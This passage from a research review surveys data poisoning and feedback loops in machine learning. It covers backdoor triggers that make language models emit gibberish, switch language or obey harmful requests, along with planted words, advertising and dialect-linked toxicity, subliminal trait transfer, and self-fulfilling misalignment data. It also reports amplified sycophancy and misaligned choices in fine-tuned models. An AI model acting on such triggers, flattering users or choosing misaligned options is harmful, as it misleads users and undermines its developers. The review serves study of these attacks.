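Random tokens are about as unlikely as text can be under a language model, so poisoned data evidently doesn't need to agree with the model to work. The clean text probably did little to dilute the attack because it didn't contain the trigger, so training on it rarely counteracted the new response.

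The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in two other attacks. One taught a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the other taught Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that ended with a trigger. German is presumably more probable than gibberish under a model, but the attacks used different models and stages of training, so we can't tell from the number of examples each needed whether more probable responses need fewer. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone, the model gradually switched to German less often.

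### Common and rare target words

The vermilion experiments did vary a word's earlier probability at a fixed dose, but they measured how far the word leaked into other answers. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) measured how often an attack achieved its goal. They fine-tuned 12 open models on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples were creative writing tasks, such as composing a poem for a given title, with answers that mentioned a chosen word. When each answer mentioned the word five times, the models used it in 50% to 65% of new poems, depending on the word.

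The words were "birds", "1997", "Guatemala" and "Michael Jackson". The first two each appear over 100 million times in a large collection of web text, and the other two 6 or 7 million times. The attack succeeded somewhat more often with the more common words (rank correlation 0.30, p = 0.04). This is weak evidence that agreement helps. The test covered 12 models but only four words, which also differ in kind, and a word that is common on the web may still be unlikely in a particular poem. Sun and colleagues do not settle on a cause for the correlation.

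The models' existing knowledge had a clearer effect when the attacker targeted a category instead of a single word. Ten poisoned examples containing seven different years led the models to write an average of 39 different years, about four-fifths of which were not in the poison. The attack succeeded 77.9% of the time. With people's names it succeeded only 12.7% of the time, and the models mostly repeated two or three names from the poison. Years form a compact group that the models had already learned, so a few examples were enough to make the models write others.

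### Poison that worsens an existing bias

Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, tried to strengthen a bias that language models may already have. They fine-tuned two Llama models, with one billion and three billion weights, on ordinary instructions mixed with poisoned examples. Each poisoned example paired a prompt in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) with a toxic answer based on a racial stereotype. They then gave the models prompts in AAVE and the same prompts in Standard American English (SAE), and used a separate program to score the toxicity of the answers:

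| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | 1B, AAVE | 1B, SAE | 3B, AAVE | 3B, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 5.30 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 3,960 | 7.99 | 1.79 | 3.42 | 1.21 |
| 200 | 3,996 | 23.84 | 11.5 | 35.07 | 4.47 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 16.58 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 4.36 | 0.56 | 1.45 | 0.49 |
| 200 | 15,000 | 66.1 | 7.40 | 2.43 | 1.82 |

Toxicity usually rose more for prompts in AAVE, the dialect of the poisoned examples, but the proportion of poisoned data had an erratic effect. With 200 poisoned examples, increasing the number of clean examples from about 4,000 to 15,000 lowered the larger model's toxicity score from 35.07 to 2.43 but raised the smaller model's from 23.84 to 66.1.

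Abbas and colleagues argue that the poison released biases the models already had, because the poisoned models also produced racial slurs that were not in the poisoned data. That may be right, but fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the data are harmless. The experiment also lacked two useful controls at the same dose: toxic answers to SAE prompts and counter-stereotypical answers to AAVE prompts. Without them, the experiment can't distinguish a strengthened existing bias from a newly learned link between a dialect and toxic answers.

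Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, studied simpler classifiers that make yes-or-no decisions about people. Their attack exaggerates a correlation already in the data by adding training examples that approve every member of the advantaged group and refuse everyone else. A naive Bayes classifier multiplies the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent. If 60 of 100 applicants from the advantaged group and 40 of 100 from another group received a loan, the classifier gives a member of the advantaged group odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, of approval from group membership alone. Adding 100 approvals for the advantaged group and 100 refusals for the other raises those odds to 160 to 40, or 4. Chan and Tong proved that with enough such examples, and random values for the other features, the classifier decides by group alone.

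The attack trains a stand-in for the classifier, finds people whose predicted label departs from the biased rule, and adds copies of them with the biased label. It chooses these people because a label has the most effect when it contradicts the model's prediction, even though the added examples agree with the model's overall bias.

Bias can also grow when one model learns from another. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) poisoned 50 of a teacher model's 10,000 training examples with advertisements for a fictitious company called Gibble. They then trained a smaller student model on the teacher's answers. On tasks that neither model had trained on, the advertising appeared in 5.6% of the teacher's answers and 33.4% of the student's. It never appeared in answers from models trained without the poisoned examples,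 so the bias came from the attack.

The student probably became more biased than the teacher because it saw many more biased examples. The teacher advertised Gibble in about 69% of its answers on the student's training tasks, so the student saw perhaps 3,500 biased examples, while the teacher had seen 50. In a narrower attack on product-review summaries, with 25 poisoned examples, the rate rose only from 69.4% in the teacher to 76.9% in the student, a difference no larger than the variation between runs.

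### Images that leave little to learn

If an example has little effect once the loss on it is low, someone could use this to stop a network from learning. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) did this in *Unlearnable Examples* to keep companies from training on people's photographs without permission. They added faint loss-minimising noise to the training images, like that in hypocritical examples, but minimised the loss over the network's weights as well as the noise. They trained a network for a few steps, adjusted the noise to reduce the loss further, and repeated this until the network made hardly any mistakes on the altered images.

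A new network trained only on CIFAR-10 images altered with noise scored 19.9% on ordinary photographs, compared with 94.8% for one trained on the originals. The new network began with random weights, so the noise could not have reinforced anything it had already learned. This is probably a form of gradient starvation, in which the network learns the noise instead of the objects.

The noise works much less well when the network also trains on clean images. With noise on 80% of the images, accuracy was 86.9%, slightly above the 84.3% of a network trained only on the clean 20%. The altered images taught the network very little, but they didn't damage what it learned from the clean ones. The noise can still protect individuals if it is added to all their pictures. A face-recognition network correctly identified clean photographs of 50 such people only 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone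 else.

This protection is easy to undo, so the noise blocks learning without making anything the network has learned harder to change. Training designed to resist adversarial examples brought CIFAR-10 accuracy back to 79%, even with slightly stronger noise. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 works on preventing or erasing learning, found that such protection is often shallow, meaning that small changes to a trained network's weights can recover the knowledge it was supposed to lack.

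### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Poisoned text usually shows the behaviour it teaches. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an exception that they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers and discard any output that contains anything else. They train a student, which starts as the same model, on these lists without the instruction. The student sometimes becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

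The lists are close to what the student would have written. If the student gives a number a probability of 0.10 and the teacher gives it 0.12, training on the teacher's output produces an expected push of only 0.02. But all these small pushes come from the same change, the one that made the teacher favor cats.

Cloud and colleagues explained the transfer with an argument about gradients. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and a small change Δ gives the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix of how much each weight affects each output on the unrelated task. To a first approximation, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by JΔ. With a squared-error loss, training the student to match those outputs moves its weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this direction with Δ is the squared length of JΔ, which is never negative, so the student never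 moves away from the teacher's change and usually moves partly along it. If Δ was a gradient step towards the trait, the student's step strengthens the trait too.

A model with two weights, u and v, illustrates this. The trait's strength is 2u + v, the output on the unrelated task is u + v, and both weights start at zero. Training the teacher on the trait moves u twice as far as v. If they reach 0.2 and 0.1, the trait's strength is 0.5 and the unrelated output is 0.3. The student is trained only to produce 0.3 on the unrelated task. Gradient descent raises its two weights equally, to 0.15 each, so the trait rises to 0.45 although the student never trained on it. If the student had started with both weights at 0.3, matching the teacher's output would have lowered them to 0.15 each, and the trait would have fallen from 0.9 to 0.45.

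The argument covers only a single small step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested it over a full training run, using a small network with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three spare outputs. They trained the teacher on digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned to match only the teacher's three spare outputs, on images of random noise. It could then recognise 55% of digits, compared with about 10% by guessing.

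At 78% of the steps, the student's gradient pointed at least slightly towards better digit recognition. The average cosine was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part of each gradient, digit accuracy fell to 10%, but the student learned the spare outputs as well as before. This is good causal evidence for the argument in a small network.

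Researchers disagree about when the transfer occurs in language models. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. In one of Alibaba's Qwen models, the preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%, depending on the size of the addition. When they trained all the weights, the transfer disappeared. It also nearly disappeared when the standing instructions at the start of the prompt differed between training and testing.

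*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) transferred a preference while training all the weights of a smaller model, so LoRA isn't essential, though it may make a model easier to influence. In PoisonForge, the attack succeeded 43.1% of the time with LoRA and 4.7% with full fine-tuning, although the full fine-tuning runs also used a learning rate one-tenth as high.

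A shared starting point helps a great deal, but it isn't essential either. In tests on a family of small models, Tang and colleagues checked whether each student preferred the target animal more strongly than every comparison student did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students did, and the median rise among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% did, with a median rise of 0.8 points.

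It is also unclear which part of the data carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work that traced most of the transfer to a few positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the teacher's numbers destroyed the effect. But when Tang and colleagues replaced them with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, one family of models kept 40% to 92% of the transfer and another kept 5% to 36%.

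These experiments don't establish whether students learn a trait more easily if they already lean towards it. They may not even show that a preference passes from one model to another because, as *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out, a teacher that prefers owls might pass on the concept of owls without the preference.

### Writing about misaligned AI

Training text that describes how AI systems behave could affect how a model behaves when it acts as one. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, proposed in 2025 that text about misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) might be self-fulfilling. *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* argues that training a model to predict articles about powerful AI with bad goals may make it more likely to adopt such goals. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a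 problem*, Turner says the idea is still "pretty hypothetical".

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested it by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. One trained on ordinary text and another on text from which they had filtered most discussion of AI. The other two trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents, in which AI systems facing difficult choices acted either badly or well. The researchers then asked each model what it would do as an AI assistant in thousands of situations, with one aligned and one misaligned option. The table gives the share of misaligned choices:

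| Training text | Situations covered by the artificial documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The second row supports Turner's hypothesis, since removing what people have written about AI made misaligned choices rarer. But the filter also removed neutral discussion of AI, so the hostile portrayals may not be the whole cause. The documents about misaligned AI had only a small effect, which didn't extend to other situations.

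Of the available experiments, this one comes closest to comparing agreeing and disagreeing data at a fixed dose. But the ordinary model's 45% is near the 50% expected from guessing, so on average it held neither answer firmly. The algebra would then give similar pushes in both directions, 0.55 for a misaligned label and 0.45 for an aligned one. Agreement therefore can't explain why one set of documents moved the rate by 36 points and the other by 6.

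The model may have strongly favoured one option in some situations, even if the average doesn't show it. Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 documents of each kind for every situation in the first column, and have released their models and data. Sorting the situations by the ordinary model's choice would show whether documents that agreed with that choice had more effect than documents that contradicted it.

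The experiment also gives some evidence about entrenchment, because all four models then received the same training in following instructions and behaving safely. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model pretrained on documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model pretrained on documents about misaligned AI also chose it less often than the ordinary model. Strengthening the unwanted pattern throughout pretraining had, if anything, made it easier to correct. When the researchers added such documents only towards the end of pretraining, some of the increase in misaligned choices remained after the later training. They trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

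## Successive models trained on earlier models' output

Text that one model writes can end up in the training data of the next. If each model's text carries its habits, a slight preference might grow with every generation. Cognitive scientists worked out the mathematics of such chains before large language models existed, to explain how languages change as each generation learns from the last. In the simplest case, the effect of the first learner's data fades, and the chain settles into the preferences that all the learners shared before seeing any data.

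### Where a chain of learners ends up

In iterated learning, a learner sees data, adopts a hypothesis about what produced them, and generates data for the next learner. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses learners who all assign the same prior probabilities to the hypotheses before they see any data. Each learner updates these probabilities on the data using Bayes' rule, then draws a hypothesis at random from the updated probabilities. The paper proves that, as the chain of learners grows, the chance that a learner holds a given hypothesis converges to that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever data the first learner saw.

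Suppose the learners want to know how often a source answers A, and their prior is Beta(2,8). This prior acts like ten imaginary observations, two of A and eight of B, so the learners initially expect A 20% of the time. The first learner sees ten real answers, nine of them A. Adding the imaginary ones gives 11 A's out of 20, an expected rate of 0.55. The first learner then draws a rate from its updated beliefs and uses it to produce ten answers for the second learner, of which 5.5 are A on average. The second learner's expected rate averages (2 + 5.5)/20 = 0.375, the third's 0.2875, and the fourth's about 0.244. Each generation halves the distance to 0.2, because every learner starts from the same prior but only the first sees the real answers.

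If each learner saw 90 answers, the imaginary ones would make up only a tenth of the total, and the distance from 0.2 would shrink by 10% per generation instead of by half. The chain's average would still approach 0.2. Individual learners' rates vary around that figure as much as the prior allows, typically between about 0.08 and 0.32.

In the proof, if one learner's hypothesis follows the prior distribution, its data have the distribution the next learner expected, so a random draw from that learner's updated beliefs also follows the prior. A standard theorem then guarantees that the chain converges to the prior from any starting point, provided every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other. The chain therefore weakens a pattern that starts out more common than under the prior and strengthens one that starts out less common.

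*Iterated learning* (Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky, 2007) confirmed the prediction with people who learned mathematical functions from one another's answers. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) showed that a chain can preserve what the first learner saw if training sessions get slightly longer each generation, at least when the learners choose from a discrete set of languages. In the Beta example, the sessions would have to grow faster. If successive sessions had 10, 40, 90, 160 answers and so on, the expected rate would level off at about 0.39.

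### Learners that pick the single best answer

Griffiths and Kalish also considered learners who adopt the most probable hypothesis instead of drawing one at random. Suppose two languages have prior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Each learner hears one utterance, half of all utterances fit both languages equally well, and 5% contain an error. If the learners draw at random, 60% of them eventually speak the first language. If they always pick the likelier language, about 95% do, because they choose the first language whenever an utterance fits both. The result would be the same if the first language had any prior between 0.5 and 0.95, so even a slight initial preference for a language can make it dominant.

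Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent can be interpreted as a search for the single best hypothesis, which suggests that neural networks might amplify their preferences in this way. But the amount of amplification depends on what the hypotheses are. In the Beta example each hypothesis is a rate, and a learner that picks the most probable rate can still produce a mixture of A's and B's. The chain then approaches an expected rate of 0.125, where the prior peaks, instead of 0.2, which exaggerates the preference for B only moderately.

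A learner with no prior would copy the share of A's it observed, and that share would drift at random along the chain until it reached 0 or 1.

### Language models as the learners

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, tested which kind of learner six language models resemble. They showed each model the results of ten coin tosses and asked it to predict the number of heads in 100 more. A program then simulated ten tosses at the predicted rate and put the results in the next prompt. Repeating this formed a chain. For GPT-4o mini, the chain's outcome depended on the first ten tosses, as it would if the model copied the share of heads it saw. If a model did copy that share, a chain that started with seven heads in ten would have a 70% chance of ending at all heads.

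Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B ended with the same spread of predictions from any starting point, as learners with a prior should. GPT-4o nearly always ended at all heads. Cui and Yu found that it avoided predicting zero heads, which kept the chain from ending there. The outcome therefore came from the procedure and this slight bias, and does not show that the model believed coins always land heads. When asked about life expectancy, all six models converged to similar answers from any starting point, so the same model can behave differently on different tasks.

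Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied the theory to models that learn from their own output in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. They assume that each generation picks its most probable hypothesis, and prove that after enough generations every learner holds the same one, at a peak of the shared prior. If the data are filtered between generations, the chain ends at a peak among the hypotheses that pass the filter. They call amplification inevitable, but this follows from their assumption that learners pick the most probable hypothesis, because learners who draw one at random only return to the prior.

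Ren and colleagues' first experiments used prompts, so the weights stayed fixed. Models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku inferred which of five objects switch on a light, wrote new examples based on their conclusion, and passed these to a fresh copy. The models' uncertainty fell almost to zero over the generations. The researchers then renamed one object "screen" and told the models to turn off the screen after the experiment. This irrelevant instruction made the models more likely to infer that the screen did not switch on the light, and the bias grew with each generation, especially when the examples gave little evidence against it.

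Errors accumulated as well. With one version of GPT-3.5, the rule at the end of the chain explained an average of only 4.8 of the eight original examples. When a program checked each generation's rule against those examples and the model could revise it, the average rose to 7.7.

In another experiment, the models invented acronyms, starting from 20 examples, of which two to ten were common words. By the end, common words made up 44% of the acronyms in the chains that had started with two, and over 90% in the others. When the researchers passed on only uncommon acronyms, the share of common words stayed between 22% and 50%. Filtering the output gives an outsider much more control over the outcome than choosing the starting examples.

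Ren and colleagues also trained a Llama 2 model repeatedly with DPO, with another language model judging which of its answers was more helpful. The answers grew longer each round, but more slowly when the researchers told the judge to prefer concise ones. This shows that such a loop can amplify a tendency in the weights, but the judge's bias toward long answers may have caused the growth.

### Model collapse

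In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe a different danger, which they call model collapse. They found that indiscriminate training on model-written text causes lasting defects, in which the rare cases in the original data disappear. They report this in language models and other kinds of generative model.

Part of the loss is random drift, which affects any finite sample. If a phrase has a probability of one in a thousand, 1,000 draws will miss it 37% of the time. The sampling method can also add a systematic bias. Developers often generate text at a temperature below 1, which makes likely words likelier. At 0.8, the A/B model's score gap of 2.2 becomes 2.75. If each successor exactly matches the probabilities in the text it learns from and also generates at 0.8, the gap grows by a quarter every generation, and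 the probability of A goes from 0.9 to 0.94, 0.97 and 0.99. The model's existing preference does grow in this case, but the temperature setting is the cause.

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* gives some evidence that such chains change the structure of language in particular ways. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two models with 7 billion weights for ten generations on text generated at a temperature of 0.8, restarting from the original model each time. A measure of how consistently sentence structure matched meaning rose to 0.47 in the first three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping the 70% of passages that scored best on comprehension tasks prevented the decline, but keeping a random 70% did not.

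Other researchers have replied that keeping enough human data in the training mix can prevent or reduce collapse. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) cites 2024 work by Gerstgrasser and others that shows this. To see why, suppose that in the drift example each generation refits the probability of A to 100 answers, of which ten are real, and that on average nine in ten of the real answers are A. The real answers keep pulling the probability back towards 0.9, so it typically strays by about 0.07 and cannot get stuck at 0 or 1.

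### When a bias has a ceiling

Real data can also limit the growth of a systematic bias. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) considers a model that developers regularly retrain on a growing collection of data from the internet. Each round adds m examples with human labels and k with labels from the latest model. Suppose that training never makes a model's bias exceed the bias in its data by more than δ. In the long run, the data's excess bias relative to the human labels is k/(m + k) times the model's, and training adds at most δ to that. The model's bias therefore exceeds that of the human labels by at most δ(m + k)/m.

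If training adds at most two percentage points, the ceiling is four points when half the new labels are human and 20 points when a tenth are. With no human labels, there is no ceiling. The result also requires the bound δ to hold for every mixture of data that arises over successive rounds of training.

How labels are chosen has a large effect on δ. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of female health workers, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, who look the same in the pictures. If a model always gives its most likely answer, it labels every new photograph "nurse", which makes the next dataset more lopsided. If it samples from its probabilities instead, it labels two-thirds of them "nurse" and the proportions stay the same.

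Their experiments followed this pattern. Feedback was stable for an image classifier trained on skewed labels, but it substantially increased gender bias in a system that labelled people's roles in pictures. Language models produced more toxic and repetitive text, and the increase was much larger with beam search, which looks for highly probable text, than with random sampling. Training a language model until it overfitted its data made beam search behave more like sampling and stabilised the loop. The analysis assumes that the inputs never change, so it does not cover loops in which a model alters what its users do.

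Some developers already try to keep model output out of their data. Taori and Hashimoto report that Google researchers began watermarking the company's machine translations because they worried the translation model was training on its own output.

### Planted traits over many rounds of fine-tuning

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of whether a language model's traits grow when successive versions are trained on earlier versions' output. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) The researchers first trained a model on examples of one of seven traits: what they call bliss (a mystical, emotional tone), superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, contempt for humanity, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, or misalignment, for which the examples were risky financial advice.

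The model with the planted trait then produced training data for the next model, and so on. GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 questions for the trait, on a scale from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if the score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait. The results depended on the kind of training and on where each round started:

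| Training data in each round | Starting point of each round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The last model's answers to questions | Original model | Traits mostly stayed level or faded |
| Documents the last model wrote | Original model | 12 of 270 runs amplified the trait |
| Documents the last model wrote | Last model | No clear amplification |
| Preferences for the last model's answers | Last model | Reliable amplification, though not of every trait |
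| Preferences for the last model's answers | Original model | Almost no amplification |

The few cases of amplification in ordinary fine-tuning were fragile. A Qwen model with 4 billion weights became much more superstitious when the researchers planted the trait with 24 examples and used 30 or 40 answers per round, but with 26 planted examples the trait nearly vanished by the sixth round. Results were steadier with more answers per round. With 250 or 1,000, the bliss trait stayed roughly level, and in a longer experiment it lasted at least 20 rounds without growing.

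Roe and colleagues repeated the amplified runs with new random numbers. When they started from the same planted model, 43 of 170 repeats amplified the trait again, 36 of them for hopelessness. When they also planted the trait afresh, only one of 170 did. Planting accounts for part of this difference. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 examples could turn a barely detectable trait into a strong one, so a fresh attempt often produced no trait to amplify.

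The document experiments used three of the traits and four models, with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Of the 12 runs that amplified a trait, five involved bliss, five Nvidia and two misalignment. In the largest model, bliss and misalignment grew with 30 documents per round but stayed level or faded with 50. Several of these cases recurred when the researchers changed the learning rate or the number of examples per training step, so they were probably not all due to chance.

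When a trait did grow in these experiments, the writing usually got worse. The most superstitious model produced little except lucky emojis, and some of the hopeless models repeated "I'm sorry". A high score can therefore reflect repetition as much as a stronger trait. Sycophancy was an exception, as the amplified models stayed fluent while praising plans such as giving up medication.

### Why continual preference training differs

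For the preference experiments, Roe and colleagues used DPO with the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected, to imitate users who always like the newest version better. When each round continued from the previous model, superstition and bliss rose strongly, contempt for humanity rose moderately, and misalignment hardly rose. Superstition and bliss had started at about the original model's level, so the test had not detected these planted traits before they began to grow.

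The DPO formula explains much of this. Let p be the probability that the latest model shows the trait and p₀ the probability that the original does. A pair favours the trait with probability p(1 − p₀) and opposes it with probability (1 − p)p₀. The difference is p − p₀, so the expected push on the trait at the start of a round is β(p − p₀)/2. If p₀ is 0.1, the push is 0.05β when p is 0.2 and 0.25β when p is 0.6, so a trait that has begun to grow gets a stronger push in the next round.

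Restarting each round from the original model breaks this cycle, because training has to rebuild the trait from p₀ instead of adding to earlier changes in the weights. Amplification then appeared only with a constant learning rate and a large set of 600 pairs per round, and even then the score stopped rising after the second round.

Continually training a model on its own documents did not amplify any trait, so continuing from the last model was not enough by itself. This is consistent with the average update being zero when a model trains on labels sampled from its own probabilities. The preference determines the direction of the change. The experiment assumes that this preference never weakens, but real users might tire of an extreme trait.

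Most of the amplified DPO models also stayed fairly coherent, although their sentences became much shorter. A developer could therefore overlook the change more easily than a page of emojis. The researchers did not try to train the traits out again, so it remains unclear whether the traits had become harder to remove as well as stronger.

### Whether a fading trait is a return to the prior

In the runs that restart from the original model, that model serves as the shared prior. The theory predicts that a planted trait should fade towards the original level, faster when each round has little data, and this is roughly what happened. Traits that held steady also fit the theory, because a noisy score might not reveal a slow decline. In the Beta example with 1,000 answers per generation, the expected rate would fall only from 0.9 to about 0.77 after 20 generations.

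But the traits may have faded for a simpler reason. Each model copies its predecessor imperfectly, and copying errors could weaken any unusual trait without pulling it towards a particular level. All the planted traits were stronger than in the original model, so they would be expected to weaken under either explanation. An experimenter could test this by starting one chain with a trait above its original level and another with the same trait below it. If the prior is responsible, the trait should approach the same level in both chains.

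The rare amplified runs are harder to reconcile with learners that sample from their beliefs, because the expected rate for such learners moves steadily towards the prior. The runs may fit learners that pick the best hypothesis, since those can get stuck at a smaller peak, and a loop of repeated emojis might be such a peak. This is speculative, and chance explains a good deal when the chains are this sensitive to two extra examples. The theory does not apply directly to continual training, where each model starts from its predecessor's weights, so the learners no longer share a prior.

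### Biases the model already had

By contrast, the theory predicts that a tendency already in the original model should survive, and that it may grow if training or sampling favours likely answers. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, leaned further to the political right over successive rounds of training on its own text. The lean kept growing when they used methods that reduced model collapse, and different sets of neurons seemed to be responsible for the lean and the collapse.

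The same researchers offer an explanation in *How Machine Learning Models Amplify Bias During Training*. In a simulation, they repeatedly fitted a simple distribution to samples from the previous fit, and the distribution barely changed over ten rounds. When they weighted the samples by a biased distribution that stood for pretraining, the bias grew. If GPT-2's lean came from its pretraining, the growth of that lean and the fading of the traits planted by Roe and colleagues could both be shifts towards what the original model favoured. The comparison is loose, because the two studies used different models, data and measures.

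Proskurina and colleagues also studied an existing bias. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion weights on 27,752 human-written biographies and then, for five rounds, on biographies it had written itself. After each round they measured how differently the model recognised men's and women's occupations from real biographies. The model wrote its text either by continuing the opening of a real biography or by imitating three examples, and each round started from the last model or from an earlier copy. A higher figure means a larger gap between men and women:

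| How the model wrote, and where each round started | Human text only | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openings, last model | 13.18 | 15.84 | 15.37 | 15.90 | 20.37 | 19.38 |
| Examples, last model | 13.18 | 16.36 | 18.82 | 15.64 | 13.93 | 13.45 |
| Openings, earlier copy | 13.18 | 17.51 | 17.40 | 14.15 | 18.34 | 17.92 |
| Examples, earlier copy | 13.18 | 16.39 | 16.44 | 18.15 | 19.66 | 18.90 |

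Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before a model's abilities decline. The first round supports this, since the gap widened by about three or four points while scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than two. After that, the growth in bias and the decline in ability are harder to separate. In the second row, the gap returned almost to its starting value, but by then the model did no better than guessing on the knowledge test.

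In the runs that continued from the last model's weights and used real openings, the model became relatively better at recognising nurses when they were women and professors when they were men, so the change followed associations it already had. When the researchers restarted from an earlier copy, again with real openings, nearly all of the increase in bias came in the first round, so the bias did not compound every generation.

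## Deployed systems that shape the data they later learn from

A deployed system can affect its future training data without writing any of it. A bank that uses a model to approve loans can learn whether an applicant will repay only by lending them the money. If the model wrongly rejects reliable borrowers of a certain kind, the bank never sees the repayments that would correct the model.

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort such loops by what the system's decision changes:

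- The training data. The decision determines which outcomes anyone observes, as with the rejected borrowers.

- The users. Speech recognition that works badly for non-native speakers may drive them away, leaving even fewer of their voices in later data.

- The person. Someone who reads recommended news may change their opinions.

- The measurements. A borrower who repays a loan gets a higher credit score, which affects the next application.

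- The outcome. A lender may charge a risky applicant a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

One system can contain several of these loops. Pagan and colleagues find that the loops can preserve, strengthen or reduce a bias.

### Patrols and crime records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. The patrols record the crimes they find, and these records affect where the next patrols go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. A single officer covers two districts. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, and its colour shows the district. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour to the urn.

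Suppose the urn starts with six balls for North and four for South, and every patrol finds one crime, whichever district it visits. The officer has a 60% chance of going north. A patrol in North makes the count seven to four and raises the next day's chance of going north to 64%. A patrol in South makes it six to five and lowers that chance to 55%. The average of the two results, weighted by how likely each is, is 60%. If the first four patrols went to North, North, South and North, the chance after each would be 64%, 67%, 62% and 64%.

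Although the districts have the same amount of crime, the share does not tend to return to 50%. Ensign and colleagues show that the long-run share is a random draw from a distribution that depends only on the starting balls. In this example it averages 60% and typically falls between 45% and 75%. An officer who chose districts by tossing a fair coin would eventually learn that the crime rates were equal.

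North's early lead becomes entrenched, which can happen even when every record is accurate. South would need two extra balls to even the count when ten balls are split 6 to 4, but 200 when 1,000 balls are split 600 to 400. This is not amplification, because North's share of the balls doesn't grow on average.

When crime rates differ, the long-run result is more extreme because the loop exaggerates even a small difference. Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in North and an 11% chance in South. Ensign and colleagues prove that South's share of patrols approaches 100%, even if North's share was larger at first.

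That limit can be very far off. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour, South's share would typically reach 60% after about 7,000 recorded crimes, which would take one officer about 180 years of daily patrols. Reaching 90% would take more than a trillion recorded crimes. A larger difference in crime rates or discarding old records speeds this up.

Ensign and colleagues simulated patrol allocation with data from Oakland, California. The two districts with the most incidents on record had 609 and 379. Estimates of drug use implied 3.69 and 2.82 new incidents a day, so the first district should have received 56.7% of patrols. The simulation assigned patrols by drawing from an urn of balls that represented the two districts, and each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Over 1,000 days, the allocation moved towards sending every patrol to the first district.

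To correct the problem, they give discoveries less weight in districts that the police visit often. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and records the crime only if that ball belongs to the other district. If 90% of the balls are for North, the officer keeps one in ten discoveries there and nine in ten in South. The chance of visiting a district and keeping a discovery made there is then the same for both (0.9 × 0.1 for North and 0.1 × 0.9 for South), so the new balls reflect only the crime rates. With crime rates of 10% in North and 11% in South, South's share settles at 52.4%.

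The corrected urn model came close to the right split for Oakland. The same kind of filter worked on a simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing program, although the simulation's predictions remained noisy. The filter changes only the program's input records, so a police force could use it without access to the code.

Residents also report crimes, and their reports needn't depend on where the police go. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first Oakland district about 60% of patrols, much closer to the correct 56.7%. But they assume that both kinds of record reflect the true crime rate. They note that real crime reports are often skewed by area and type of crime, in which case the correction might fail.

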